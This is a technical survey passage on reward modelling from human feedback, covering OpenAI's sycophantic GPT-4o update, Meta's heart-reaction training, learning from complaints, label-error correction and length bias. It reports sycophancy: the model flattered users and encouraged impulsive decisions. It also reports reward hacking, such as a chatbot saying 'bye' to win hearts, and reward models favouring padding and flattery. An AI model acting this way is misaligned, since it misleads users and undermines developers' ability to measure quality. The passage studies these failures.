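In 2024, however, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner didn't change. Choices between two answers therefore drift less than verdicts on whether answers are acceptable. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are verdicts on single answers, so they may drift as those verdicts did. Chen and colleagues could remove most of the drift by measuring how verdicts on other unchanged models had moved in the same month, but a company that replaces its models every few months may have no unchanged models to compare against.

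### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had recognised the problem, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

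In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It gave more detail on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and the update had added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

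Suppose, for example, that the main reward scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, and the thumbs reward scores the flattering answer 3 points higher. If the thumbs reward has a weight of 0.1, the honest answer still wins by 0.7 points, but at a weight of 0.5 it loses by 0.5 points. OpenAI didn't publish the weights it used.

The tests before release did not measure sycophancy, and they missed the problem. The standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial liked the update. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI decided to go with the users' response. The trial relied partly on thumbs ratings, as did the new reward, so if people press thumbs-up for flattery, flattery raises both the training reward and the trial result.

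OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment". It wrote that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had "likely" amplified the shift, and that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse. The thumbs reward was new, and the tests failed to catch the result. But neither account describes retraining the model without that reward, so we don't know how much of the sycophancy the ratings caused.

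The company said that problems with a model's behaviour could now block a release even when user trials looked good. It promised to test for sycophancy, take its testers' impressions more seriously and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It also promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback.

### Heart reactions at Meta

An experiment at Meta gives clearer evidence of how ratings affect a model. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how heavily training weighted a reward learned from users' heart reactions.

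Users gave hearts to about 0.1% of replies. The researchers collected a million replies, including 100,000 with hearts, and trained a reward model to predict the probability p that a reply would get one. The loss was −log p for a reply with a heart and −log(1 − p) for a reply without. This loss treats every reply without a heart as a failure, although most users never react to anything.

The researchers also trained all three versions on a helpfulness reward and a safety reward, both learned from paid labellers' comparisons. They then tested each version on at least a million live prompts.

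| Weight on the heart reward | Hearts from users | Score on the helpfulness reward | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase means about 128 hearts per 100,000 replies instead of 100. However, the model also became less helpful by the labellers' standard, more cheerful, and more likely to end conversations. In some chats it said goodbye at every turn.

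People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely to get one. The reward model therefore scored "bye" highly, even though people were responding to the conversation rather than the word. Comparisons reduce this problem because both replies answer the same message, so a preference for one can't be due to how pleasant the conversation was.

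The heart model was also poor at telling factual replies from false ones, and it sometimes gave lower scores to justified refusals. It still predicted hearts very well, and its average score across ten earlier chatbots correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. But hearts mostly measured tone. Han and colleagues found the smaller weight a reasonable compromise and recommended using the heart reward only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

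### Learning from complaints

Users give far more feedback in words than through votes or ratings. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examined WildChat, a collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. About 27% of user messages refined an earlier request or commented on the answer, and about 1% contained praise. If someone asks for more statistics, a language model can rewrite the earlier answer to include them. The rewrite and the original then form a preference pair, with the rewrite as the preferred answer.

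Jin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on such pairs. An AI judge, acting as the user, compared its answers with ChatGPT's original ones. The model's win rate rose from 32.5% to 52.0%. But a version trained on rewrites made without the complaints reached 46.3%, so the complaints added only 5.7 points.

The researchers kept only rewrites that an existing reward model scored above the original and that passed other quality checks. Without filtering, the gain on this kind of test fell from 23.4 points to 2.5. Data from 1,268 users also worked better than the same amount from 10 users, which suggests that collecting data from a more varied group helps.

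Other results were less encouraging. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) had a stronger model rewrite 20,000 answers that users had complained about, either with or without the complaint as input, then trained smaller models to imitate the rewrites. With WildChat data, including the complaints increased Mistral-7B's score on the short questions of MT-bench from 5.8 to 6.3 out of 10, but lowered its score on WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests, from 51.7 to 31.8.

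One explanation Liu and colleagues suggest is that a model learns from complaints to guess what people left unsaid. This helps with vague questions but can lead the model away from instructions that are already clear. They also found that some users in conversations from the Arena website praised a model for complying with harmful requests, to encourage it to continue. Rewarding every praised answer would therefore also reward compliance with harmful requests.

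Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that researchers have underrated users' complaints because AI judges often fail to detect the improvements they lead to. They planted errors in good answers and asked language models to revise the answers. Simulated feedback explaining what was wrong raised the share of errors fixed from 86% to 96% for a large model and from 43% to 78% for a small one. In real conversations, feedback raised it from 70% to 89% for the large model and from 26% to 53% for the small one.

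For planted errors that the large model had fixed only with feedback, an AI judge preferred the corrected answer just 55% of the time. The figure for real conversations was 34%, but this is weaker evidence. Another AI model had decided which answers were fixed, and its decisions matched human checks well on the planted errors (a kappa of 0.81) but poorly on the real conversations (0.24).

Earlier results from Liu and colleagues partly support the argument. In their Arena conversations, a reward model scored the rewrite based on the complaint above the alternative only 19% of the time when given just the original request, and 48% when also given the complaint. The choice of test therefore accounts for much of the apparent harm, but even the fairer test showed no advantage from using the complaint. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tested only whether feedback helps repair a particular answer.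 A model trained on many such repairs could still learn to apply one user's wishes to everyone, and the researchers' own filter rejected about half of the real complaints as unsuitable for other people asking the same question.

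## Measuring and correcting random label errors

Paid labellers, forum voters and chatbot users all make mistakes. Developers usually can't tell which labels are wrong, but they can estimate how many are. If the mistakes are random, developers can also work out how they affect the reward model and partly correct for the effect.

### From agreement to accuracy

Two labellers who agree may both be wrong, so an agreement rate isn't an accuracy rate. Suppose each comparison has one right answer, and two labellers each pick it with probability p, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

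agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p, and assuming that labellers do better than guessing, gives

p = [1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)] / 2

The InstructGPT labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, which would make each of them right about 84% of the time. The 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and workers would mean an accuracy between 75% and 76%.

This changes how to read a reward model's test score. Developers usually test reward models on single labels that they kept out of training. A perfect reward model matches such a label only when the label is right, so with the InstructGPT labellers it would score about 84%. It would also agree with the labellers more often than they agree with each other. A reward model that is right a share m of the time would score

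measured accuracy = m × p + (1 − m) × (1 − p)

The second term is there because the model also matches the label when both are wrong. InstructGPT's reward model matched 69.6% of the choices of labellers it hadn't learned from, which would mean a true accuracy of about 79%. But this estimate assumes that the model's mistakes are unrelated to the labellers'. If both tend to favour long answers, the true figure is lower.

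The agreement formula assumes that both people are equally accurate, but Anthropic's 63% figure measures agreement between researchers and workers. If the researchers were right 84% of the time, the workers would be right about 69% of the time.

Comparisons also vary in difficulty. Suppose labellers always get 46% of the comparisons right and guess on the other 54%. They agree on all of the easy ones and half of the hard ones, so their agreement rate is again 73%. But each labeller is right only 73% of the time, not the 84% the formula gives. The formula overestimates average accuracy whenever difficulty varies, because easy comparisons raise agreement more than they raise accuracy. Shared mistakes also make it overestimate accuracy, since labellers who all miss the same false claim still agree. And when people want different things, there may be no right answer to measure accuracy against.

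### Which labellers to trust

With three or more labellers, developers can estimate each one's accuracy without knowing any of the right answers. Let a = 2p − 1, which is 0 for a labeller who guesses and 1 for one who is always right. If labellers 1 and 2 make independent mistakes and agree at a rate A₁₂, then

2A₁₂ − 1 = a₁ × a₂

Three labellers give three such equations with three unknowns, so

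a₁² = (2A₁₂ − 1)(2A₁₃ − 1) / (2A₂₃ − 1)

For example, suppose Ana agrees with Ben on 80% of comparisons and with Carl on 74%, while Ben and Carl agree on 68%. Solving the equations gives accuracies of about 95% for Ana, 84% for Ben and 77% for Carl.

Developers can then weight each vote by the log-odds that the labeller is right, which are 2.89 for Ana, 1.62 for Ben and 1.20 for Carl. When Ben and Carl both disagree with Ana, their combined weight is 2.82, so her answer narrowly wins, whereas a simple majority vote would have chosen theirs.

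The Dawid–Skene model, published in 1979, extends this idea to many labellers who each see different items. It first estimates the right answers by majority vote and uses them to estimate each labeller's accuracy. It then weights the votes by these accuracies to improve the estimated answers, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

These methods need several labels for at least some comparisons. Stiennon's team usually collected only one label per comparison, but all its labellers also worked on a shared pool of tasks, which would have been enough to estimate their accuracy. The methods also assume that labellers make mistakes independently. If most labellers favour copied sentences because they are quick to check, as some of Ziegler's labellers seem to have done, the methods will rate those labellers as reliable and the careful ones as unreliable.

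### Audits of public datasets

Many public datasets contain only one label per comparison, so researchers can't measure agreement. Instead, they look for labels that contradict the predictions of trained models.

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) audited HH-RLHF, the public version of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They trained ten reward models on the same pairs in different orders and, for each pair, averaged the ten gaps between the chosen answer's reward and the rejected answer's. The average was negative for about 25% of the training pairs, so the models on average gave a higher reward to the answer the worker had rejected, even though they had been trained on the worker's label.

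Some of these labels look plainly wrong. When a user asked how to study efficiently for a test, the worker was recorded as preferring "That's a tough one" to a paragraph of sensible advice, and the average gap was −5.86. Other pairs were close to a tie. When a user asked for help with a running routine, both answers were questions, one about what kind of running the user liked and the other about what kind of programme, and the average gap was 0.003.

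The researchers also sorted a separate set of pairs by average gap and had GPT-4 relabel them. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the most negative gaps, 54.4% of those with gaps near zero, and 95.6% of the 500 with the largest positive gaps. The method is therefore good at finding suspicious labels. However, the ten models were trained on the same data, so they share any biases they learned from it, and GPT-4 may share some of those biases too.

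Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, found something similar with a much smaller reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. They compared a version that had trained on HH-RLHF with an earlier one that hadn't. The earlier version agreed with 57% of the dataset's 160,800 labels and the later one with 74%. In the remaining 26%, the later version still scored the rejected answer higher. (The paper's abstract ties the 26% to pairs that a language model had also labelled differently, but its results give it as a share of all pairs.)

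GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs where both the earlier and later versions of the model matched it, and on 34% of the pairs where neither did. Training on the labels also made the model contradict some labels that the earlier version had matched. These pairs make up 8% of the dataset and are included in the 26% whose labels the later version contradicted.

About a quarter of HH-RLHF's labels may be wrong. The agreement formula gives almost the same number, and *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) cites concerns that the dataset contains more than 25% noise. But a reward model can also disagree with a label because the model is wrong, so the true share of wrong labels could be lower. If 10% of labels were wrong and the model were independently wrong on 20% of pairs, the model and the labels would still disagree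 on 26% of pairs. Expert checks of a random sample could separate the two kinds of error, but neither audit included them.

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports label error rates for five datasets, measured with Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that contradict a model's predictions.

| Dataset | Who labelled it | Items | Flagged as possible errors |
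|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | Forum voters | 355,456 | 47.8% |

The last two rates are probably far too high. The HH-RLHF row has exactly twice as many items as the dataset has pairs, so the program seems to have checked each answer alone. A worker may reject a good answer because the other one was better, and a program given only the rejected answer will flag the label. If the researchers treated SHP the same way, the problem would be worse, since both replies in every pair have more upvotes than downvotes, and the same reply can win one pair and lose another. The other three datasets have ratings of single answers, which suit this kind of check.

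### What reversed labels do to the reward

Suppose a share P of careful people prefer the first output, and each label is then reversed with probability e. The share of labels that favour the first output becomes

(1 − e)P + e(1 − P) = e + (1 − 2e)P

If random errors flip a fraction e of the labels, and e is 20%, an output that should be preferred 90% of the time is labeled as preferred only 74% of the time. The reward gap that best fits the labels falls from 2.20 to 1.05. The better output still gets the higher reward as long as e is below 50%.

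Im and Li study both these reversals and labels that become more random as the true reward gap shrinks. In the second case, labellers prefer the first output with probability σ(gap/ω), where a larger ω means they are less certain. The table compares 20% reversals with ω = 2, which halves every gap.

| Preference without errors | Gap | Preference with 20% reversed | Gap | Preference with ω = 2 | Gap |
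|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 56% | 0.24 | 55% | 0.20 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 74% | 1.05 | 75% | 1.10 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 79% | 1.35 | 91% | 2.30 |

The two kinds of error have nearly the same effect on a 90% preference but very different effects on an obvious choice. If 20% of labels are reversed at random, no output can win more than 80% of the time, so no observed gap in log-odds can exceed 1.39.

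Halving every gap between rewards does little harm, because the best policy for the penalised reward depends only on the reward divided by β, so developers can compensate by halving β. But reversed labels shrink large gaps more than small ones, and changing β can't correct this uneven shrinkage.

The Bradley–Terry model requires gaps between scores to add up, and reversed labels also prevent this. Suppose output Y is truly 2 points better than W, and W is 2 points better than Z. With 20% of labels reversed, each of these gaps appears to be 0.99, for a total of 1.97. But when people compare Y with Z directly, the gap appears to be only 1.32, so no set of scores fits all three comparisons.

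The fitted scores can therefore depend on which outputs people compared. Say output X is 5 points better than Z, and people compare X only with Z. X then appears to be 1.36 points better than Z. If people compare Y with W and W with Z, Y appears to be 1.97 points better than Z. The fitted scores then rank Y above X, although X is the better output and every comparison favoured the better of its two outputs.

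Random errors also make each label less informative. For two outputs of similar quality, reversals shrink the winner's lead over 50% by a factor of 1 − 2e, while the random variation in the count hardly changes. That variation falls with the square root of the number of labels, so matching the precision of error-free labels takes about

1 / (1 − 2e)²

times as many. This is 1.6 times as many at a 10% reversal rate, 2.8 times at 20%, 6.3 times at 30% and 25 times at 40%. Larger gaps cost more to measure. At 20%, measuring the gap behind a 90% preference takes about six times as many labels. If 47.8% of SHP's labels really were random reversals, a developer would need about 500 times as many of them, which is another reason to doubt that figure.

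Developers can use the same formula to decide whether to buy several labels for each pair. With labellers who are right 84% of the time, one label is worth 0.46 of an error-free label. A majority vote of three is right 93% of the time and worth 0.74. Single labels on three different pairs are worth 1.39 in total, so when new pairs are cheap, it is better to label more pairs once each. This supports the choice Stiennon's team made. Repeated labels are more useful in a test set, where they raise the score a perfect model could reach.

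Im and Li prove a related result for direct preference optimisation and similar methods. They assume that a language model represents prompts as points clustered around two directions, with one answer preferred in each cluster. If the clusters are tight and far enough apart, the trained model makes almost no mistakes on new prompts as long as

e ≤ ½ − C√(log N / N)

where N is the number of preference pairs and C is larger for looser clusters. Apart from the slowly growing logarithm, N must again grow with 1/(1 − 2e)². When the clusters overlap, the same error rate does much more harm. The proof covers only the early part of training, before the loss has fallen far. That is fairly realistic, since developers stop early to avoid overfitting, but real preferences rarely form two neat clusters.

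### Changing the loss

The simplest remedies keep every label and change the loss. Let g be the reward of the answer labelled better minus the reward of the other answer. The ordinary loss is −log σ(g). The loss for the reversed label is −log σ(−g), which equals the ordinary loss plus g.

Label smoothing treats each label as slightly uncertain:

smoothed loss = (1 − α) × loss(label) + α × loss(reversed label) = loss(label) + αg

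Here α is a small number such as 0.1. The added term penalises large gaps, so the gap on a single labelled pair stops growing at log[(1 − α)/α], or 2.2 when α is 0.1. This limits how far a model can memorise a wrong label. It can also help with correct labels. When Wang and colleagues trained on only the 10% of their data with the largest gaps, the training loss quickly fell towards zero while the loss on new pairs rose. Smoothing prevented this and made the model more accurate.

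Smoothing does not recover the original gaps, however. Reversals have already shrunk them, and smoothing shrinks them further. To undo the reversals on average, the loss has to change in the opposite direction:

corrected loss = [(1 − e) × loss(label) − e × loss(reversed label)] / (1 − 2e) = loss(label) − eg/(1 − 2e)

To see why this works, let R be the loss on the right label and W the loss on the wrong one. With probability 1 − e, the recorded label is right and the numerator is (1 − e)R − eW. With probability e, the label is wrong and the numerator is (1 − e)W − eR. The W terms cancel in the average, leaving (1 − 2e)R. Dividing by 1 − 2e gives R, the loss an error-free label would have given.

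The corrected loss has two practical problems. On a single pair, it falls without limit as the score gap grows, so a large model can keep lowering it by memorising labels. It also needs a good estimate of the reversal rate e. Suppose the true rate is 10%, so a 90% preference appears as 82%. If the developer assumes a rate of 20%, the corrected preference is (0.82 − 0.2)/0.6, or about 103%. No score gap can produce a probability above 100%, so training will push the two scores apart indefinitely.

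A third option leaves the loss alone and builds the errors into the predicted probability:

loss = −log[(1 − e)σ(g) + eσ(−g)]

Christiano's team assumed that 10% of answers are random, which gives an error rate e of 5%. Under this assumption, a surprising label may be a slip, so it changes the model less. If a label contradicts a reward gap of 5, ordinary training narrows the gap with a strength of 0.99, compared with only 0.02 when e is 20%. This protects the model from obvious slips but makes its own confident mistakes hard to correct, because the labels that contradict them have little effect.

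If labellers record how strongly they prefer an answer, developers can also vary the smoothing to match. *Beyond Binary Preferences* tests a method that counts "significantly better" as a 95% preference and "negligibly better" as 65%. With Llama 3.1 and HelpSteer2, it scored 72.2% on RewardBench, against 80.2% for a method that requires larger score gaps for stronger preferences, but with HelpSteer3 it did better, at 80.5% against 77.1%.

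### Finding the wrong labels

Developers can look for the wrong labels and remove or reverse them, rather than treating every label as equally doubtful. To find them, Wang and colleagues divided the training pairs into tenths by the average gap from their ten reward models, then trained a new reward model on each tenth. Models trained on the lowest two tenths did worse than guessing on new pairs, and those trained on the next two did about as well as guessing. Reversing the labels in the lowest two tenths made those pairs useful for training.

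The poor results from the lowest tenths don't prove that those labels were mistakes, because the researchers had selected labels that contradicted the general pattern in the data. The same is true of the Quora votes that the Alibaba team filtered out. This selection also explains the improvement after reversal. GPT-4's disagreement with the most extreme labels is stronger evidence, but it supports reversing only those labels. Near a gap of zero, GPT-4 agreed with the original label slightly more than half the time, so reversing such labels would not help.

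The researchers also used the average gap as a margin m, with the loss −log σ(g − m), so that training pushes for a larger gap g on pairs where the ten models' average gap was large. The formula in the paper puts the margin outside the logarithm, where it would have no effect on training. They combined margins, smoothing and reversed labels in four ways and used each resulting reward model to train a policy. GPT-4 compared each policy's outputs with those of a policy trained with an ordinary reward model. On harmlessness, the best of the four won 69% of comparisons and lost 7%. The effect on helpfulness was much smaller, with wins of 20% to 28% and losses of 16% to 21%. The researchers trained the policies without a KL penalty, so these differences may be larger than they would be in normal use.

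Pan and colleagues' method, SelectiveRM, looks for labels that disagree with those of similar answers. It tries to match each labelled answer to a prediction that the reward model made for some answer. A match is worse if the two texts differ in meaning or if the label and the prediction disagree. The method keeps only the best matches, up to a set share of the data. If Cleanlab flags 20% of the labels, SelectiveRM keeps 80%.

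To test it, the researchers turned the ratings in three datasets into "good" and "bad" labels and reversed a random 20% of the labels. The table shows how well each method's predictions matched the original labels, measured by R². An R² of 1 means the predictions were perfect, and 0 means they were no better than always predicting the average.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Best earlier method | SelectiveRM |
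|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.087 | 0.275 | 0.308 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.395 | 0.456 | 0.461 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.642 | 0.752 | 0.772 |

Earlier methods already achieved most of the improvement over ordinary training. For every method, the researchers trained only a small network on top of an existing reward model, which they left unchanged. That model had already learned a good deal about preferences from other labels, which makes contradictory labels easier to find than they would be for a developer starting from scratch.

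SelectiveRM can also discard a correct label because it is unusual. For example, two answers about a medicine may be identical except for one digit in the dose, but one is right and the other is dangerous.

### Checking a small sample

Developers can avoid some of the guesswork about the error rate by having experts check a small random sample of labels. If they are estimating a single error rate and it is about 20%, checking 400 labels gives a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. They can then use the estimate directly in the corrected loss.

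But some labels are more likely to be wrong than others. The SelectiveRM team later published a method that estimates a separate error rate for each item. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, use two rates for each answer x: μ(x) is the chance that a good answer gets a "bad" label, and ν(x) is the chance that a bad answer gets a "good" one. If the recorded label r is 1 for good and 0 for bad, the corrected label is

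(r − ν(x)) / (1 − μ(x) − ν(x))

When μ is 0.1 and ν is 0.3, a "good" label becomes 1.17 and a "bad" one becomes −0.5. Neither value makes sense alone, but the average over many labels approaches the right value. For a truly good answer, 90% of the labels are "good" and 10% are "bad", so the average is 0.9 × 1.17 − 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 1.

The recorded labels alone aren't enough to determine these rates, so CleanRM trains a small network to predict them, adjusting the network until the corrected labels have the same relationship to the texts as the labels in the checked sample. It then trains the reward model with a version of the corrected loss that uses both rates.

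The test used the same three datasets, with 5% of the training labels as the checked sample. The chance of introducing an error into each remaining label depended on another reward model's predictions.

| Method (R²) | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Corrected loss, one error rate for all items | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
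| SelectiveRM, no checked sample | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| Best earlier method with a checked sample | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Using a single error rate recovered about half of CleanRM's gain on HelpSteer, 40% on UltraFeedback and a quarter on PKU-SafeRLHF. Estimating separate rates mattered more than having a checked sample, since SelectiveRM did almost as well as the best earlier method that used such a sample. Building the separate rates into the predicted probability, instead of using them to correct the loss, lowered R² on HelpSteer from 0.343 to 0.232.

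The checked sample could be smaller still. On UltraFeedback, the gains levelled off once the sample reached about 60% of its full size, or 3% of the training data. A larger sample made almost no difference when 5% of labels were wrong but a clear difference when 15% were.

Pan and colleagues also trained policies with these reward models. On a test designed to provoke toxic answers, Qwen3-8B's safety score was 0.287 after ordinary reward training and 0.515 with CleanRM. Another AI model judged the answers.

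CleanRM works on labels for single answers, such as likes, and leaves comparisons for future work. The "clean" labels in its experiment were just the datasets' original labels. To get cleaner labels, a developer would have to pay experts or collect repeated labels, and the experts would also make mistakes, probably on the same difficult items as everyone else.

### Adding errors on purpose

*Beyond Binary Preferences* measured how quickly reward models get worse as label errors increase. The researchers trained a model based on Llama 3.1 on HelpSteer2 after replacing some of its labels with random ones. The labels have seven levels, from a strong preference for one answer, through a tie, to a strong preference for the other. A random label therefore reverses the original preference three times in seven, turns it into a tie one time in seven, and otherwise leaves the winner unchanged.

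| Labels replaced | Preferences reversed | Turned into ties | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 11% | 4% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 21% | 7% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 32% | 11% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 43% | 14% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

A reward model can still score 75.7% when half of its labels are random, because this reverses only about 21% of the preferences. By the earlier formula, each label is then worth roughly a third of a clean one, so the model has the equivalent of a smaller dataset.

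Small differences in the table may be due to chance. On RewardBench's reasoning questions, accuracy fell from 80.4% to 61.9% when half the labels were random, then rose to 72.4% when three quarters were. It was still 66.8% when every label was random and the model had nothing to learn from them. The models were trained with a loss designed for graded preferences. The study didn't repeat the experiment with ordinary Bradley–Terry training, so it doesn't show whether the graded-preference loss makes reward models more robust.

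Standard remedies for label errors help much less when researchers haven't deliberately added errors to the data. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary Bradley–Terry training with label smoothing and with an ensemble, which combines the scores of several reward models. The comparison used two small models from Google's Gemma family, trained on a public collection of preference pairs.

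| Model and training pairs | New pairs from the same collection: ordinary / smoothing / ensemble | RewardBench: ordinary / smoothing / ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 | 68.8 / 68.5 / 69.9% | 64.5 / 61.1 / 65.2% |
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 | 72.1 / 71.5 / 72.8% | 68.2 / 70.6 / 67.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 40,000 | 74.5 / 74.7 / 75.1% | 75.7 / 76.6 / 77.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 400,000 | 76.6 / 76.6 / 76.9% | 77.5 / 79.2 / 78.2% |

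On new pairs, smoothing changed accuracy by at most 0.6 points in either direction, and the ensemble added at most about one point. Ten times as much data added 3.3 points for the older Gemma model and 2.1 for the newer one. The test labels also contain errors, which hide part of any real improvement.

The proposed method builds each score from a small number of active features. With 40,000 pairs, it added 5.4 points for the older model. At an artificial noise rate of 40%, it beat ordinary training by up to 16.7% and did about as well as ordinary training does at 10% to 20% noise.

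### Why artificial errors are easier to fix

These methods probably work less well on real labels than in experiments with random reversals. A random reversal is just as likely to affect an obvious comparison as a close one, and it is easy to spot when the comparison is obvious. Suppose 20% of labels are reversed at random and a label contradicts the expected choice. If 98% of careful people would have made that choice, the probability that the label was reversed is about 92%. If only 60% would have made it, the probability is about 27%, and the label more likely records a real preference.

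People make more mistakes on difficult comparisons. Researchers on Stiennon's team agreed with each other on 80% of the easiest pairs and 65% of the hardest. Under the agreement formula, those rates imply accuracies of about 89% and 77%, so errors were roughly twice as common on the hardest pairs. A developer who applied the average error rate to every pair would correct the easy ones too much and the hard ones too little.

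The two papers by Pan and colleagues give some idea of how much it matters whether the error rate varies between items. Both used the same three datasets and the same underlying reward model, but the first reversed labels at a uniform rate and the second varied the rate. On HelpSteer, the R² from ordinary training was 0.087 with uniform errors and −0.187 with varying ones. On the other two datasets, R² hardly changed, so varying errors aren't always more harmful.

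Even the varying errors were independent of each other, but real errors often aren't. For example, labellers who skim a long proof will tend to miss the same mistake. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that SelectiveRM may fail when errors follow a consistent pattern that resembles a real preference. The wrong labels are then consistent with each other, so a method that uses contradictions to find errors will keep them and may discard the few correct labels.

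## Finding and reducing learned biases

More labels average out random errors but not a consistent bias, which the reward model learns more precisely. Suppose labellers pick the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. An estimate of this rate from 100 labels would usually fall between 50% and 70%, and an estimate from 10,000 labels would usually fall between 59% and 61%.

### How length gains weight

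A reward model can learn to favour length even from labellers who don't care about it. Suppose labellers always choose the more accurate answer, which happens to be the longer one in 70% of pairs. The reward model can measure length perfectly, but it can tell which answer is more accurate only 65% of the time. If its mistakes about accuracy are unrelated to length, the best prediction adds up the log-odds from the two clues:

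- Length: log(0.70/0.30) = 0.85
- The model's own judgement of accuracy: log(0.65/0.35) = 0.62

When the clues point to different answers, the longer answer scores 0.23 higher. Favoring the longer answer is correct as a prediction, since it is more accurate in about 56% of such pairs. It stops being correct during policy training, because the policy can make its answers longer without making them more accurate.

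A more capable reward model that judged accuracy correctly 80% of the time would give that judgement a weight of 1.39, enough to override length when the two conflict. But length would keep its weight of 0.85, so padding a response would still raise its score.

### Changing one feature at a time

If a reward model usually gives higher scores to longer answers, the longer answers may just be better. To test whether a feature such as length itself affects the score, researchers change that feature, keep the rest of the answer as similar as they can, and measure how the score changes. They then ask people to compare the same two versions.

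Stiennon and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in 2020. Labellers made small improvements to summaries, and other people compared the two versions without knowing which had been edited. When the edit shortened the summary, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model preferred the improved version 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people (an appendix gives 66.0% and 76.2%). When the edit lengthened the summary, the rates were almost equal, at 89.2% for the reward model and 88.6% for people.

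Over all the edits, the reward model was only about two points below people, so the bias was hard to see in the average. The averages imply that about three quarters of the improvements made the summary longer, so better summaries did tend to be longer in this task, as in the example above.

The team also added "What should I do?" to summaries of posts from a subreddit where people share embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. A 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the summary higher with the irrelevant question 66% of the time, presumably because many other posts do ask for advice. The larger model did so only about a quarter of the time. But it scored a title repeated twice higher than the same title written once in 42% of cases, against 15% for the smaller model.

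Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, turned the idea into a general procedure:

1. A language model rewrites an answer to exaggerate one feature, for example by turning a paragraph into a numbered list.
2. The language model rewrites the result again to remove the feature. Researchers compare the two rewrites and leave out the original, so any side effects of rewriting should appear in both versions.
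3. The reward model scores both versions.
4. Three people choose between the same two versions, and the majority decides.

They applied this to 100 questions for each of five features: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. Four reward models, all trained on Skywork's mix of human and AI labels, disagreed with the human majority on 39% of pairs on average. Disagreement was highest for jargon and vagueness, at over 50%.

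Matching how often people choose a feature isn't enough, because a reward model can still disagree with them on individual pairs. The reward models chose flattering answers slightly less often than people did, but disagreed with people on about 41% of the pairs, not much better than the 50% expected from random choices. Some of this disagreement must come from the human votes, since a majority of three is unreliable on a close pair.

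The researchers also checked 2,500 of the training pairs. When only one of the two answers used jargon, people had preferred that answer 54.4% of the time. Reward models can apparently turn a slight preference like this into a strong one. On the rewritten pairs, the correlation between an answer having more of a feature and being preferred averaged −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models.

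### How much of the improvement is length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how length bias affects a policy. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on three kinds of preference data: human comparisons of answers to general questions (WebGPT), Stack Exchange votes, and pairs of responses a language model generated by following good or bad instructions (RLCD).

To separate the effect of length from other improvements, researchers sorted outputs into groups of similar length and compared the rewards within each group before and after training. On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82 overall, but by only 0.02 among outputs of similar length.

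| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Average output length before and after training, in tokens (pieces of text) | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Wins against the starting model: learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Wins against the starting model: reward for length only | 56% | 59% | 64% |
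| Wins against the starting model: longest of eight samples | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The Stack Exchange figure may understate the role of length, because the starting model's answers were already close to the maximum the researchers allowed.

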